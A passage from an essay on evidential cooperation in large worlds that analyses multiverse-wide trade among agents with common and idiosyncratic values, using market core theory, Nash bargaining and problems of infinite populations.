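$$\frac{\text{correlated agents who share the common values}}{\text{correlated agents who share the idiosyncratic values}}.$$

The piece gives no agreed size for this ratio, because its writers disagree about how closely an agent's values correlate with its way of making decisions.

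In Forethought's example, the core almost determines the terms, because extra units of the common good never lose their value. As in Conley's case of strict nonsatiation, almost everyone contributes everything, with at most a thousand of the million agents keeping anything. With diminishing returns, the core can allow a wide range of ways to divide the contributions, so ECL may persuade everyone to contribute something without settling how much each should contribute.

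### When every agent wants something different

If each agent wants something no one else wants, such as simulations of itself, help becomes a private good again. The core theorems fit this case better, except that each value system has its own price, so there are as many goods as traders.

Counting resources instead avoids this. Suppose there are only ten kinds of region, each with a billion owners, and every agent wants space in some of them for its own purposes. Space that one agent uses is unavailable to the others, so the economy has ten private goods and very many traders. This is the most favourable case for market prices. The QR code example fits it well, since Alice's wish is unusual but many people could fulfil it.

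The same agents would be hard to trade with. Their partners must know each unusual goal well enough to serve it and predict who would reciprocate. Distant agents may overlook goals that nobody else shares, although they might find some through simulation, which would use resources. Treutlein leaves open whether the multiverse contains a few clusters of similar values or about as many types as players. If there are only a few clusters, agents could easily learn what others value but competition would be weak, while the opposite would hold if there were many types.

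Tastes also affect how much there is to trade. Forethought notes that people today behave roughly as if they spent fixed fractions of their resources on different kinds of goods. Such agents would not devote a larger share to common goods when cooperation made those goods effectively cheaper. They would therefore keep substantial resources for private goals, and a market in help with those goals could exist alongside the common project.

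### Common values, rich regions and infinite populations

A very common value system resembles a large trader. In the theory of markets with atoms (large traders), a second identical seller is enough to restore competitive terms. This does not work if the two sellers share a goal, because neither gains by taking business from the other. Competition would require a rival with similar resources and different values. A single rich region distorts terms less if many poorer regions own the same kinds of resources and want other things.

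Treutlein considers three agents dividing a surplus of 1, two of whom have the same utility function. If their shared goal gains $g$, the product of the three agents' gains is $g^2(1-g)$. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes this product, which gives $g = 2/3$. Nash bargaining therefore favors values held by more agents in this case too, so poor agents with common values would prefer it, while rich agents with rare values would prefer the market. If each side finds its own rule more obvious, they have no shared focal point.

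Finally, these models assume finitely many agents, although Treutlein thinks that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. He hopes that grouping similar agents would approximately recover the finite model, but allows that a continuum of value systems could raise new problems. Aumann's continuum does not solve this by itself, because it assigns every group of traders a definite share of the population, and the groups in an infinite list of A's and B's need not have one. Listing the agents as A, B, A, B, and so on makes half of them A's, while listing the same agents as A, A, B, A, A, B, and so on makes two thirds of them A's. In the square-root example, an A's competitive utility is 0.5 in the first case and 0.354 in the second, so agents who wanted to trade at market prices would first have to agree on how to count one another.
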